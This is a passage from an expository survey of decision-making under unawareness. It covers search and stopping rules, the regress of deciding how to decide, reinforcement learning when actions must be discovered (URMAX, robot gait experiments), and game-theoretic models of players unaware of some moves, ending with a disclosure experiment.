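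The best policy is to take the action with the highest reservation value, for the same reason that the company starts with omega. That action has a better chance of making the others unnecessary, and the others will still be there if it fails. This requires that taking one action leave the rest unchanged. The simple formula for the value of discovery also requires that the prospects of discovery never improve. Then, if an agent is indifferent about looking for another option now, she won't prefer to keep looking after the next discovery, so she can ignore later discoveries when calculating the value of this one.

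Separating discovery from inspection helps show which cost matters more. The tenant would gain 4 if each listing cost her 1 less, but only 2 if each viewing did. Greminger proved that when people discover options one at a time and there are enough options, lowering the cost of discovery always helps more than lowering the cost of inspection.

### When searching gets easier or harder

*Searching for “Arms”* (Fershtman and Pavan, 2025) presents a more general model, in which the agent can try an option repeatedly, receiving payoffs while she learns how good it is. For example, a city may hire the same contractor many times or pause to advertise for new ones. Each option has an *index*, the highest average payoff per period that the agent can expect by choosing when to stop using it, with later periods counting for less. An option that yields 100 in the first period and nothing afterwards has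 an index of 100, because the best time to stop is after one period.

Searching also has an index, calculated by assuming that the agent makes the best use of whatever she finds, including any further searches. Fershtman and Pavan proved that she should always take the action with the highest index, whether that is searching or trying a particular option. The search index depends only on the state of the *search technology*, meaning what earlier searches cost and found. If a contractor does poor work, the city may become more willing to advertise because its current contractors look worse, but the index for advertising does not change.

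Actions that open up further choices often have no index, so it is surprising that searching has one. In Fershtman and Pavan's example, a machine pays 1,000 the first time and then either 1 or 10 every time after that. A second machine can pay 100 once or 11 every time, and the agent must choose between these permanently when she first uses it. She should take the 100 and return to the first machine if that machine settles at 10, but take the 11s if it settles at 1. The best use of the second machine depends on the first, so no single number can describe its value. Searching avoids this problem because the best use of new options, for the purpose of calculating the search index, does not depend on the old ones.

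Search is *stationary* if its costs and prospects stay the same. If search is stationary or improves over time, an agent who searches never needs to return to the options she already had. She searched because the search index was at least as high as any of theirs. Their indexes do not change while she leaves them alone, and the search index does not fall, so searching remains at least as good as going back. The tenant, for example, never needs to return to the unviewed apartments in poor areas as long as new listings keep coming.

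If further search becomes less worthwhile, an agent can end up returning to an option she had passed over. Suppose she draws prizes between 0 and 1, as before, but the first draw costs 0.02, the second 0.08 and the third 0.18. The reservation values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If her first prize is 0.5, she draws again, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. If her second prize is 0.3, she stops and takes the 0.5, because it is more than 0.4.

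She can work out each of these thresholds as if the next draw were her last. If she has 0.6 before the second draw, she will have at least 0.6 after it and will never pay for a third, so the option of a third draw cannot affect her decision now. This shortcut fails when search improves. Suppose the next draw costs 0.08, every later draw costs 0.02, and she already has 0.7. She should take the next draw, even though it alone would gain her only 0.045 on average, because it gives her access to the cheaper draws, which are worth 0.8. After the expensive draw she can expect 0.82, or 0.74 after subtracting its cost, which is more than the 0.7 she has.

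Data on internet searches fit the idea that people return to earlier options. Fershtman and Pavan (2026), in *Non-Sequential-Non-Cascading Clicking in Online Consumer Search*, cite work by Jeziorski and Segal which found that about half of people did not click on advertisements in the order listed, and that over half of those who clicked more than once went back up the list after clicking on something lower down. An agent in Fershtman and Pavan's model can also go back up the list if reading further gets harder and lower advertisements are less promising. But people might also click this way because they glanced at the whole page before clicking anything.

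### Searching for something known to exist

In Simon's account, disappointment lowers the aspiration level. Banchio and Malladi (2025), in *Rediscovery*, describe a case where disappointment should raise it. A company knows that a competitor has built a product of a certain quality, but does not know how. It can test designs, each at a cost, and knows that similar designs have similar quality.

Suppose the designs lie on a line from 0 to 1, the competitor's product has a quality of 1, and moving a distance *d* along the line changes quality by at most 2*d*. The company tests the design at 0.3 and finds a quality of 0.4. A design of quality 1 must be at least 0.3 away, so it has to be at 0 or between 0.6 and 1. The test would have ruled out fewer designs if the result had been better. A quality of 0.8 would have ruled out only those between 0.2 and 0.4.

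Banchio and Malladi proved that the company can search from one end of the line to the other, stopping at the first design that exceeds the current threshold. The threshold rises because each failure leaves fewer places for the good design to be. The company never goes back to an earlier design. This policy maximises the company's worst-case payoff, but a company that cared about its average payoff might prefer a different policy.

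Whether failure should make someone more or less demanding depends on what she learns from it. A tenant who sees ten bad apartments may reasonably conclude that good ones are rare and lower her standards. But if she knows that a friend found an excellent apartment in the same few streets, she has a reason to keep looking.

### What the rules assume

An agent can calculate a reservation value for discovery only if she has probabilities for how good undiscovered options will be. She can use a catch-all with a range of possible values instead of describing each option, and experience with similar searches may supply the range.

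The tenant may be able to learn the probabilities as she searches. Fershtman and Pavan's result allows this if she learns from what her searches find, but the index becomes harder to calculate. Greminger explains why. Discovering several promising listings might make her more optimistic about future ones before she has viewed any of them. The value of discovery then rises while her best available option stays the same, so she can no longer ignore later discoveries. She can still find a lower bound on the value of discovery by considering only the next few discoveries, and an upper bound by imagining that the next one would reveal all the probabilities.

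The rules also assume that options are independent. If a tenant can learn about other apartments in a building by viewing one, that viewing is worth more than the apartment's own reservation value reflects. Weitzman thought it would be hard to turn this into a simple rule. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, consider another connection between options that Pandora's original rule does not cover, where the payoff depends on everything the agent has found rather than just the best item.

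Finally, discoveries must not change the value of old options, though they often do when someone's awareness is growing. When the tenant realised that interest rates might rise, buying became less attractive. If an apartment with a terrace makes her realise that she cares about outdoor space, she will revalue every apartment she has seen, and one she passed over last week may become her favourite, even if search is stationary.

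### Deciding how long to decide

Working out when to stop also takes time. The tenant could ask whether the calculation is worth doing, then whether that question is worth considering, and so on. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* includes "Have I worked out enough alternatives to choose from?" among the questions that start this regress. People stop at some point in daily life, and the philosophical problem is to explain what makes stopping rational.

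The regress is also a problem for economic models. If an agent chooses imperfectly because thinking takes time and effort, it seems inconsistent to assume that he chooses perfectly how much to think. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) answers this objection. In an example adapted from the paper, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. He has all the information he needs but does not know the answer, so his options include trying to work it out on a calculator. He may not know whether his calculator can do this, so buying a book of algorithms is also an option.

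Lipman starts with the list of basic actions and adds every way the agent could reduce his uncertainty about them, then every way of reducing his uncertainty about those methods, and so on. He proves that this process eventually reaches a list that another step would leave unchanged, although it may have to continue beyond an infinite number of steps. That list already includes every way of thinking further, so no higher-level decision remains. The agent takes the option that looks best to him, which may be to stop thinking and choose.

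The agent does not have to go through these steps himself. The theorist uses them to find a complete description of the agent's options as he sees them. Lipman's result therefore shows that economists can consistently assume that an agent picks the method of deciding that seems best to him. It helps the agent much less, because it takes his first impressions of each method as given, and they may be badly wrong. It also starts from a fixed list of basic actions, so he cannot use it to decide how long to spend trying to think of a new one. Simon's house seller uses a more practical method, adjusting her price without ever calculating the best one.

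### How people generate options

Simon tried a form of satisficing on two middle-game chess positions. The next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could go in about 10²⁴ ways. He looked for a move that led to a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's replies, which let him examine fewer than 100 sequences of moves.

Nelle and Cushman (2022), in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*, tested whether people stop thinking of options when they reach a good one. They compared two simulated agents. One decides in advance how many options to consider, and the other decides after each option whether to continue. Both consider the most promising options first, so the first agent's last option tends to be worse than its earlier ones. The second agent's last option tends to be better than its earlier ones, because finding it made the agent stop.

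Nelle and Cushman first reanalysed an experiment in which 811 people had 25 seconds to name the month whose third letter is closest to Z (the best answer is May). Participants then listed the months they had considered, in order. After excluding the 14 per cent who had gone through the calendar from January, they found that people were more likely to stop after a better month. Each letter closer to Z raised the rate of stopping by about 7 per cent.

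People often think of months in calendar order, so the second experiment used 13 unrelated nouns. Participants memorised them by writing sentences, then had to name the one whose third letter was closest to A or to Z, with a bonus for better answers. Of the 225 people recruited, 167 remained after the planned exclusions. Each letter closer to the target raised the rate of stopping by about 6 per cent, so a word ten letters closer made stopping about 80 per cent more likely at that point.

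These results are good evidence that people do not fix the number of options in advance, but weaker evidence about exactly when they stop. Participants listed their ideas from memory after answering, and some may have put their chosen word last because they chose it. The experiments also did not test whether people stopped at the best time. Nelle and Cushman think the ideal rule is too hard to calculate, and suggest that people might consider just one more option at a time. If ideas come to mind in order of promise and are independent, Fershtman and Pavan's result implies that this shortcut works as well as the ideal rule.

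Nelle and Cushman also question some of the evidence for *take-the-first*, the advice to choose the first option that comes to mind. Earlier studies found that people who considered only one option tended to have better ideas than people who considered several. But we would expect this if people stop when they have a good idea. Suppose everyone's ideas are equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1, and everyone stops at the first idea above 0.8. The ideas of those who stop after one will average 0.9, while the first ideas of everyone else will average 0.4. The people who stopped early were lucky, and deciding beforehand to take their first idea would not have improved their results.

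## Learning to act well when actions must first be found

Pandora knows what a prize is worth as soon as she opens the box. Someone learning a video game without instructions has a harder task. She must find out which moves exist, then try each one to learn what it does, and every move can change the situation she faces next.

Computer scientists usually describe repeated decisions like these as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent is in some state, which is her current situation, and picks an action. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, and she receives a reward that depends on the transition. Her actions can therefore change the state, unlike the rows of the tenant's table. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest average reward in the long run. If she has a complete list of actions but does not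 know what they do, she can still learn a nearly optimal policy.

### An action for finding actions

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops the assumption that the agent knows every available action. She starts with some of the actions and can also take an *explore action*, whose only purpose is to find others. Exploring leaves her in the same state but may reveal a new action. The model is for agents who know there may be actions they are unaware of, since others would see no reason to explore.

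On this reading, a chess player explores by thinking. If she finds no good move, she has lost time, and if she finds one, she often gets a thrill, so the model has a separate reward for each case. She already knows the legal moves and is discovering which of them are useful. Similarly, although any proof is a piece of text, a mathematician looking for one searches among techniques rather than among all possible texts.

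The model represents the difficulty of discovery by D(*j*, *t*), the probability that try number *t* succeeds if *j* actions remain to be found and all earlier tries have failed. Having more actions left to find never makes success less likely. The effect of earlier failures depends on the search. The chance of success rises for someone looking for the power button on a new phone, because she has ruled out part of its surface. It stays constant if she tests moves at random. It falls for someone seeking a proof, because she tries her most promising ideas first. This is a better explanation than the one Halpern and colleagues give, that she begins to doubt a proof exists, because D already assumes there is something to find.

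### When the missing action may never turn up

Suppose there is only one state, and the agent has an action that pays 1 each time. She knows that exactly one other action exists and that it pays 9. Her chance of finding it on try *t* is 1/(*t* + 1)², which gives 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. The probability that her first two tries both fail is 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3. After three tries it is 5/8, and in general it is

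(*t* + 2) / (2(*t* + 1)),

which is always more than one half. However long she explores, she is more likely than not to miss the better action, so no method can give her an expected average reward above 5. Knowing what the action pays does not help her find it.

If the chance on try *t* were 1/(*t* + 1) instead, the probability of failing on all of the first *t* tries would be 1/(*t* + 1), which falls towards zero. The chances in the first case sum to about 0.64, while in the second the sum grows without limit. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the values of D(1, *t*) sum to infinity, the agent can learn to play near-optimally, meaning that she can get as close as she likes to the best average reward, with a probability as close to one as she likes. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if the sum is finite and no single try is certain to succeed. The condition about certainty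 excludes cases like the phone, where searching the whole surface must eventually reveal the button.

The sum matters because 1 − *x* is never more than e^(−*x*). The probability that every try fails is therefore at most e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the chances. If *S* goes to infinity, that probability goes to zero.

How quickly the sum grows determines how long she needs. The table compares three hypothetical searches for a single missing action.

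| Probability that the first *t* tries all fail | Growth of the sum | Tries for a 90% chance of success | Tries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to the power of *t* (a 1% chance each time) | Like *t* | 230 | 459 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | Like ln *t* | 9 | 99 |
| 1/(1 + log₂(*t* + 1)) | Like ln(ln *t*) | 511 | About 6 × 10²⁹ |

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Size here includes the number of states and actions and the reliability the agent demands. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) state in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* that she can learn in polynomial time exactly when the sum of the first *T* chances is at least a positive constant times ln *T*, plus another constant. The third search does not meet this condition, and the time it needs grows exponentially.

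An agent has to know something about how the search works to tell which kind of search she is in. She cannot learn this from her failures alone, because even a thousand of them are compatible with either kind. Whether the chances sum to infinity depends on all the tries still to come.

### The URMAX algorithm

When near-optimal play is possible, the URMAX algorithm achieves it. URMAX extends RMAX, an earlier algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz for agents who know all their actions. The basic version assumes that the agent knows upper bounds on the number of states, the number of actions, the highest reward, and the time a good policy takes to get close to its long-run average reward.

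1. The agent builds a provisional model in which every action she has not tested enough, including exploring, leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest possible reward forever.
2. She works out the best policy for this model and follows it. Its optimism leads her to try whatever she knows least about.
3. Once she has taken an ordinary action often enough in a given state, she replaces the optimistic entry with the results she has observed.
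4. If exploring reveals a new action, she adds it to the model and tests it in the same way.
5. Once she has explored enough in a state without success, she sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so she never explores there again.
6. She recalculates the best policy after each change, until nothing is left to test.

"Enough" in step 5 is the smallest number of tries whose chances of success sum to at least ln(4*N*/δ), where *N* is the limit on the number of states and δ is the probability of error she will accept. With one state and δ = 0.05, the sum must reach ln 80, or about 4.38. If each try has a 1 per cent chance, she should give up after 439 failures. If there were an action to find, the probability of that many failures in a row would be only about 1.2 per cent. With 100 states, she would need 899 tries in each, only about twice as many as with one state.

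This threshold applies only to the next discovery. An agent that may be missing several actions in one state should restart the count after each discovery and accept a smaller risk of error each time.

Unlike a reservation value, the number 439 does not depend on the cost of a try or how much better a new action might be. URMAX can ignore both because the agent acts forever, so the effect of any finite amount of exploration on her average reward eventually disappears. The tenant needs an apartment for only a few years, so she could not justify 439 viewings this way.

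The full version of URMAX does not need the upper limits. The agent starts with low guesses at these limits and raises them each round. Between rounds, she follows her latest policy long enough that the next period of testing will not lower her average. She eventually plays near-optimally, but she never finds out that she is doing so.

She does not need to know how many actions she is missing, but she does need to know D(1, *t*) and to assume that having more left to find never makes finding something harder. Suppose instead that it does, and that with *j* actions missing the chance of finding one on try *t* is 1/(*t* + *j*). The probability of *t* failures in a row is then *j*/(*t* + *j*). If she knows that at most 10 actions are missing, she can reasonably stop after 990 failures, because they would have a probability of at most 1 per cent if any actions remained. If 8,910 might be missing,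 she has much less reason to stop, because 990 failures would have a probability of 90 per cent if that many were.

### Robots and unfamiliar controls

A robot that tests movements at random from a finite list has a constant chance of finding a useful one, so it can always learn eventually, but that chance may be tiny. Rong and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot learning to get from the centre of an arena to its edge, five metres away. Each action was a sequence of four basic movements, and it was useful if it moved the robot without making it fall. One version had about 282 billion possible sequences, and 24 hours of random testing with URMAX found 89 useful ones. When the robot tried random sequences for 24 hours without URMAX, it never got further than 34 centimetres before falling.

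In one run, a human expert gave advice, such as that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. That run produced 180 useful actions and better gaits. The best gait overall went backwards. The researchers ran each method only once, and the run with advice also allowed more ankle positions, so the advice may not explain all of the improvement. Bad advice produced worse results than random testing.

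*The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has no separate explore action. The program generates strings of up to 64 bytes, which a decoder turns into numbers, lists or text, and the environment rejects any value it cannot execute. The program starts without a list of actions or any information about their format. After separate training on each task, it succeeded in 36 of 60 attempts at unlocking a door and reaching a goal, 50 of 60 at crossing a grid, and 29 of 60 at balancing a pole. In the grid task, the environment accepted only about 1 per cent of the strings in training. The program could tolerate so many rejections because each one brought a small penalty and left its position unchanged. The designers also limited what it had to discover by choosing a code that could express every action the tasks required.

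Unknown states cause less trouble than unknown actions, according to Halpern and colleagues, because an agent who reaches a new state can apply the usual learning methods there. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose initially giving each new state the average value of the states the agent already knows. They prove that her average loss per round, compared with the best policy, then shrinks towards zero. The proof requires a "homeland condition", under which, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. The average is then an optimistic estimate, as the learning method requires. The condition is a strong assumption, and it would be wrong for an explorer from a poor country who might land in a rich one.

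### Learning from someone who knows more

Some discoveries are very unlikely to come from experience alone. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a farmer who has learned which grain and fertiliser to use for her barley, but then gets a deformed harvest. A neighbour explains that the crop has a fungus that spreads in hot weather, and that fungicide would protect the barley. The farmer now has a new variable and a new action to consider, and she probably would not have thought of either by planting more barley.

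In *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) turn such conversations into an algorithm. A simulated expert watches the agent and mostly stays silent. If the agent's recent losses exceed the expert's tolerance, the expert names an action that would have been better last time, possibly one the agent was unaware of.

Advice can also reveal a missing variable. Suppose the expert recommends fungicide one year and advises against it the next, although everything the farmer can observe is the same in both years. She concludes that the years must have differed in some way she overlooked and asks the expert, who tells her about temperature. She also asks for help if outcomes that look identical to her bring different rewards.

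Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, extend the method to sequences of decisions. When the agent learns of a new variable, she discards her old data, which lack its values, but keeps the relative probabilities of her old hypotheses, in the spirit of reverse Bayesianism. If the farmer thought it 60 per cent likely that yield depends on rainfall alone and then learns of temperature, she moves a tenth of that probability to the hypothesis that yield depends on both. She now gives 54 per cent to rainfall alone and 6 per cent to rainfall and temperature together. Innes and Lascarides chose the one-tenth share themselves, as Karni and Vierø's axioms would not have determined it.

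For single decisions, Innes and Lascarides tested the method on random problems with 12, 24 and 36 variables. The agent started out aware of one action variable and one outcome variable, and learned the best policy at all three sizes. An agent that discarded its beliefs after each discovery took longer. The tests on sequences of decisions included a coffee-fetching robot that at first knew only how to move and whether its owner had coffee. In a larger factory task, with 774,144 combinations of state and action, the agent at first believed that its only goal was to connect two parts. It learned near-optimal behaviour in both tasks.

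A lenient expert never told the coffee robot that it could fetch an umbrella, because staying dry added little to the robot's reward. This agrees with the theorem in Innes and Lascarides, which guarantees only that the agent's losses will fall to the level the expert tolerates.

The agent in this work doesn't need to estimate how likely she is to discover something. Instead, she can assume that her starting list of variables and actions is incomplete but not wrong, and that she can consult an expert who knows the whole problem and always tells the truth. These assumptions suit an apprentice, but not the first farmer to encounter the fungus, who has no such expert to consult.

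### Suspecting that one's causal model is incomplete

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, consider an agent who has no expert and may be wrong about what causes what. She assigns probabilities to several causal models, each a set of equations that describe how some variables depend on others. She acts by setting some of the variables, then updates her probabilities on what she observes. If she observes something that none of her models allows, she replaces them with others.

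In one example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects it to reduce the number of snakes by encouraging hunting, and it has not occurred to him that people might breed cobras for the money. When the number of snakes rises, he cannot explain it, so he revises his model and withdraws the bounty. In another example, the members of a fictional tribe pray before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise, but it always rises, so they never have a reason to change their minds.

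When outcomes are partly random, an agent with the wrong models may never settle on one action. Suppose she is sure that one of two levers pays off 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but does not know which is which. In fact both pay off half the time. Whichever lever she keeps pulling comes to look like the worse one, so she keeps switching forever. Any result she sees is possible under either model, so she never has to look for a third.

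These agents never suspect that their current models leave something out. To represent one who does, Halpern and colleagues add a probability ξ(*a*) that action *a* will produce something she cannot explain, and a value *v*\* for learning something unforeseeable. The value of the action is then

ξ(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (its value if no such surprise occurs).

In the tribe's case, a day with prayer is worth 9, and its members expect a day without it to be worth 0. Suppose they value each day at nine tenths of the day before. Praying every day is worth 90, and skipping one day and then resuming is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If they think skipping has a 10 per cent chance of surprising them and praying has none, skipping is worth 0.1*v*\* + 0.9 × 81. They will try it only if *v*\* is more than 171, almost twice the value of praying every day. The surprise appeals more to agents whose familiar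 options are worth less.

Unlike a user of URMAX, who knows that she is looking for actions, this agent does not have to know what form a surprise would take. But she has to supply *v*\* and a value of ξ for every action, and the model does not specify where these numbers come from or how experience should change ξ. The numbers she supplies can change what she does. For example, if the tribe's members accept that they may be wrong about the world but see no chance that skipping a prayer would surprise them, they will go on praying.

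## Games in which players are unaware of some moves

The farmer and the robot had to discover their own actions. In a game, a player may also overlook something an opponent can do, and may have to guess what the opponent has overlooked. For example, two players might know only rock and paper. If one of them thinks of scissors, he can use it to win the next round, but playing it shows his opponent the new move.

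### Why one tree is not enough

In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Halpern and Rêgo (2007) study a small game between players here called Ann and Bob. Ann can stop the game or pass to Bob, who then goes left or right.

| Moves | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops | 1 | 1 |
| Ann passes, Bob goes left | 0 | 2 |
| Ann passes, Bob goes right | 2 | 3 |

If both players know all this, Ann can expect Bob to go right, because he prefers 3 to 2. She therefore passes and gets 2. If she has never thought of Bob going right, she expects to get 0 by passing, so she stops. The full game has a Nash equilibrium in which she passes, but she cannot work it out because it depends on a move she has not thought of.

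No single tree describes this situation. Game theorists usually assume that all the players know the whole tree and know that the others know it, so including "right" would make Ann aware of it, while leaving it out would prevent Bob from playing it. In the 1960s, John Harsanyi showed how to represent many other gaps in a player's knowledge within one tree. The tree opens with a chance move that Ann can't see, which might determine Bob's payoffs, and she assigns a probability to each possibility. But this method requires her to be aware of every move.

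An *information set* is a set of points in a tree that a player cannot tell apart when it is her turn. After Harsanyi's hidden move, for example, Ann's information set contains one point for each move chance might have made. The definition needs more care when players are unaware of some moves, because a player cannot consider a point possible if she has never thought of the move that leads to it. Halpern and Rêgo therefore put two points in the same information set if the player has received the same signals at both, so her information set can include points she cannot imagine.

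### A tree for every view

Halpern and Rêgo represent such a game as a collection of trees. One tree describes what can actually happen, and the others describe the game as some player sees it, or as one player thinks another sees it. Their model links each point where a player moves to the tree she then believes describes the game, and to the information set she thinks she has reached.

Suppose Ann and Bob both know about "right", but Ann thinks there is a probability *p* that Bob does not. This takes three trees:

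- The actual game, as in the table.
- Ann's view, which begins with a chance move that determines whether Bob is aware of "right". She cannot observe the result, so both of the points where she might be are in one information set.
- The view of an unaware Bob, which leaves out "right". Ann is also unaware of it in this tree, because Bob cannot imagine her knowing about a move he has not thought of.

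An aware Bob would go right and an unaware Bob would go left, so Ann's expected payoff from passing is 2 × (1 − *p*). She passes if *p* is less than one half. If *p* is greater, she stops and they get 1 each, even though both know every move and would have done better if she had passed.

*Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg 2021) also represents such a game as a collection of standard games, which specify how each player sees the situation, how she thinks the others see it, and so on. Feinberg intends this to cover players who leave something out because they consider it unimportant, as well as those who have never thought of it. In an earlier version of this approach, the moves a player was aware of determined which game he believed he was playing. Halpern and Rêgo object that two players can be aware of the same moves, and agree about which moves a third player is aware of, but still disagree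 about which game the third player thinks he is playing.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper start with one tree that contains every physical move, and remove branches to make smaller trees. When a player is unaware of something, her information set lies in a smaller tree than the one being played. In *Self-Confirming Games*, Schipper (2017) lists the conditions these information sets must meet. For example, players have no imaginary moves, and they do not foresee becoming aware of moves they cannot currently imagine. Players in this model can miss parts of the game but cannot be deluded about it. Halpern and Rêgo's framework can also model players who are completely wrong about the game.

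### A placeholder for an unknown move

Ann may be unaware of "right" but suspect that Bob can do something besides going left. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a *virtual move* to her tree, a placeholder followed by the payoffs she expects. They compare it to how a chess program explores the tree to a certain depth and then estimates the value of the position.

Suppose Ann thinks that, with probability *q*, Bob has another move he would prefer to going left, and she expects that move to give her a payoff of *v*. Passing is then worth *q* × *v*, while stopping is worth 1. If she expects the unknown move to give her 2, she passes when *q* is more than one half. If she expects 4, she passes when *q* is more than one quarter. If she expects less than 1, she stops however sure she is that the move exists.

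Like the tenant with her catch-all, Ann has to judge whether surprises tend to be good or bad for her. To predict whether Bob would use the move, she also has to guess what it would be worth to him. Even a mistaken suspicion can affect what she does. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that a country might seek peace because it suspects its enemy of having some unknown technology.

### Generalised Nash equilibrium

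A strategy is normally a complete plan for the game, but players cannot plan for discovering a move they have not imagined. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate strategy for every game tree she might believe she is playing. In a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, each of these strategies is a best reply, within its own tree, to the strategies the other players would use there. This definition treats Ann before a discovery and Ann after it as two different players.

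If *p* is 0.3, passing is worth 1.4 to Ann, so there is a generalised equilibrium in which she passes. In it, Bob goes right if he is aware of that move and left if he is not. The equilibrium must also specify a strategy for Ann as an unaware Bob imagines her, and that strategy is to stop.

Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game in their framework has a generalised equilibrium. They join all the trees into one large standard game, in which chance first selects a tree. Each combination of a player and a view becomes a separate player, who receives a payoff only in the tree she believes in. The large game always has at least one Nash equilibrium, and its Nash equilibria correspond exactly to the generalised equilibria of the original game.

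Some generalised equilibria are implausible. In one, Ann stops whatever the value of *p*, because she expects even an aware Bob to go left. Planning to go left doesn't lower his payoff, since he never gets a turn, but if she passed, he would do better by going right. Game theorists exclude many such plans with a stricter definition called sequential equilibrium. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) extends this definition to games with unawareness.

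### When equilibrium play reveals a new move

Economists often justify equilibrium as the point where people settle after learning from repeated play and adjusting to one another. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, objects that they may be unable to settle there if playing the equilibrium makes someone aware of a new move.

In Schipper's example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an employee. She knows of two things he might do, and would prefer either to doing the job herself. She is unaware of a third option, which he prefers to the other two and which gives her a payoff of zero. She delegates, and he takes the third option. Each has acted optimally in the game as they saw it, so this is a generalised Nash equilibrium. But the manager now knows about the third option and will do the job herself next time, so this equilibrium can occur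 only once.

This is a strong objection to treating a generalised equilibrium as a long-run forecast. It does not apply to using one to predict what people will do when they first meet, although they would then have to predict each other's behaviour without any experience of it.

### Playing until nothing new appears

Schipper's solution is to let the game change as the players learn about it:

1. Each player acts rationally in the game as she sees it.
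2. At the end of the round, she adds any moves she has discovered to her view of the game.
3. The players then face a *discovered game*, which has the same possible moves and payoffs as before but gives them their new, larger views.
4. They play again, and the process continues until a round reveals nothing new.

The process must end, because players never forget a move and can have only finitely many views. Schipper calls the final game *self-confirming*. The manager and employee reach this game after one round.

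Players in this process use *rationalizable* strategies, which make sense for someone who assumes, as far as her observations allow, that the others are rational and reason about her in the same way. She does not need to know what they will do, so rationalizability suits a new situation better than equilibrium does.

Once their views have stopped changing, the players can learn about each other's behaviour as usual. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, play makes nobody aware of anything new, each player acts rationally given her beliefs, and everything she observes fits them. She may still be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently. Schipper proves that rationalizable play can lead from any finite game with unawareness to a self-confirming game that has such an equilibrium.

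The proof assumes that players care only about their payoff in the current round, so they never explore to benefit later rounds. It also assumes that a player who reaches a new outcome immediately knows what it is worth to her. Schipper acknowledges that people do not always know the value of a discovery right away. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays, he did not realise at first that they were harmful.

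### What players may never discover

Schipper's theorem does not guarantee that players will discover everything worth knowing. In an extended version of the example, one of the employee's ordinary options would let the manager respond with a move the employee is unaware of, which would give both of them their best outcome. The employee never chooses that option, because the selfish one looks better to him. The manager then stops delegating, and the employee never learns that the move exists.

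If the employee had once chosen the ordinary option by mistake, the manager would have made her move, and he would have seen that the outcome was better for both of them. They could then have settled on that outcome permanently, and the manager would never have learned about the selfish option.

Suspecting an unknown move can also lead a player to discover it. In another of Schipper's examples, two players always receive the same payoff. One can end the game for 4 each, or continue to a stage where one of his moves seems to guarantee 3. He ends the game because he is unaware that this move could give his partner a further choice. But if he suspects that his partner might do "something" there, and values it highly enough, he continues and finds out what it is. In a self-confirming equilibrium, a player can keep suspecting an unknown move only if he chooses not to investigate.

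### Revealing a possibility to someone else

The manager would gain by telling the employee about her move, but Schipper's game gives her no way to do so. Sometimes a player can reveal a possibility by using it. In another of his examples, two people play the same game twice. They want to meet but prefer different places. The first player can also opt out for a sure payoff of 2, but the second player does not know this. Only meeting at her favourite place would give her more than 2, so if he knew she had given up the sure payoff, he could infer that she was going there. She therefore opts out in the first round to show him the option. In the second round she does not opt out, and he goes to her favourite place.

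Other players do better by keeping quiet. *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2025) describes a seller whose product has a quality of 2 or 3 and a feature of type *a* or *b*. The seller may be vague but cannot lie, and receives $4 for each unit sold. The table gives the buyer's payoff in dollars.

| Units bought | Quality 2, type *a* | Quality 2, type *b* | Quality 3, type *b* | Quality 3, type *a* |
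|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

If the buyer is aware of both quality and type, the seller cannot gain by hiding either. A seller with the product in the last column will say so in order to sell four units. A buyer who does not hear this can rule that product out, which gives the seller of the next best product a reason to identify it. This continues until the buyer takes complete silence to mean quality 2 and type *a*. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

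Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2019) analyse communication of this kind in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*. Li and Schipper credit them with showing that unravelling can fail when the buyer is unaware. A buyer who has never thought of the feature cannot be suspicious when the seller does not mention it. In Li and Schipper's game, this buyer values a product of quality 2 as if it were type *b* and buys two units. If it is type *a*, the seller earns $8 instead of $4, and the buyer gets $8 instead of $14. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that an unaware buyer does not change his beliefs when the seller does not disclose a rating.

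### An experiment on disclosure

Li and Schipper tested this prediction with 804 participants in California and Xi'an. For 15 rounds, the products differed only in quality. In round 16, the experimenters introduced the feature, either to both players or to the seller alone. When the product had quality 2 and type *a*, full unravelling occurred in 39 of 73 pairs if both players had been told, but only 18 of 66 if the buyer had not. Li and Schipper count both members of each pair in their significance test, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but the overall difference is still large when each pair is counted once.

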